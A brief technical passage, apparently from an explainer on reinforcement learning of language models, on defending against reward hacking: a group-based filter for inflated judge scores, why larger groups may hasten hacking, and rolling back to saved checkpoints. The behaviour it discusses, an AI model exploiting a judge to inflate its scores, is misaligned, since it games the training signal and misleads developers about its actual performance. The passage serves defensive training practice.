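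Larger groups make the filter more reliable as long as only a minority of scores are inflated. When 30% of rollouts have inflated scores, these make up at least half of the group in only 7% of groups of 16. But Deng and colleagues found that hacking starts earlier with more rollouts per prompt, perhaps because the policy has more chances to discover a hack at each step. Enlarging the groups to strengthen the filter may therefore make it fail after fewer steps.

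Stopping early also loses whatever the policy would still have learned without exploiting the filter. Saving the policy regularly reduces this loss, because the developer can go back to a version from before the inflated scores spread, correct the judge and continue training from there. To choose that version, the developer needs labels for rollouts from several points in the run, since the filtered scores may have looked normal throughout.
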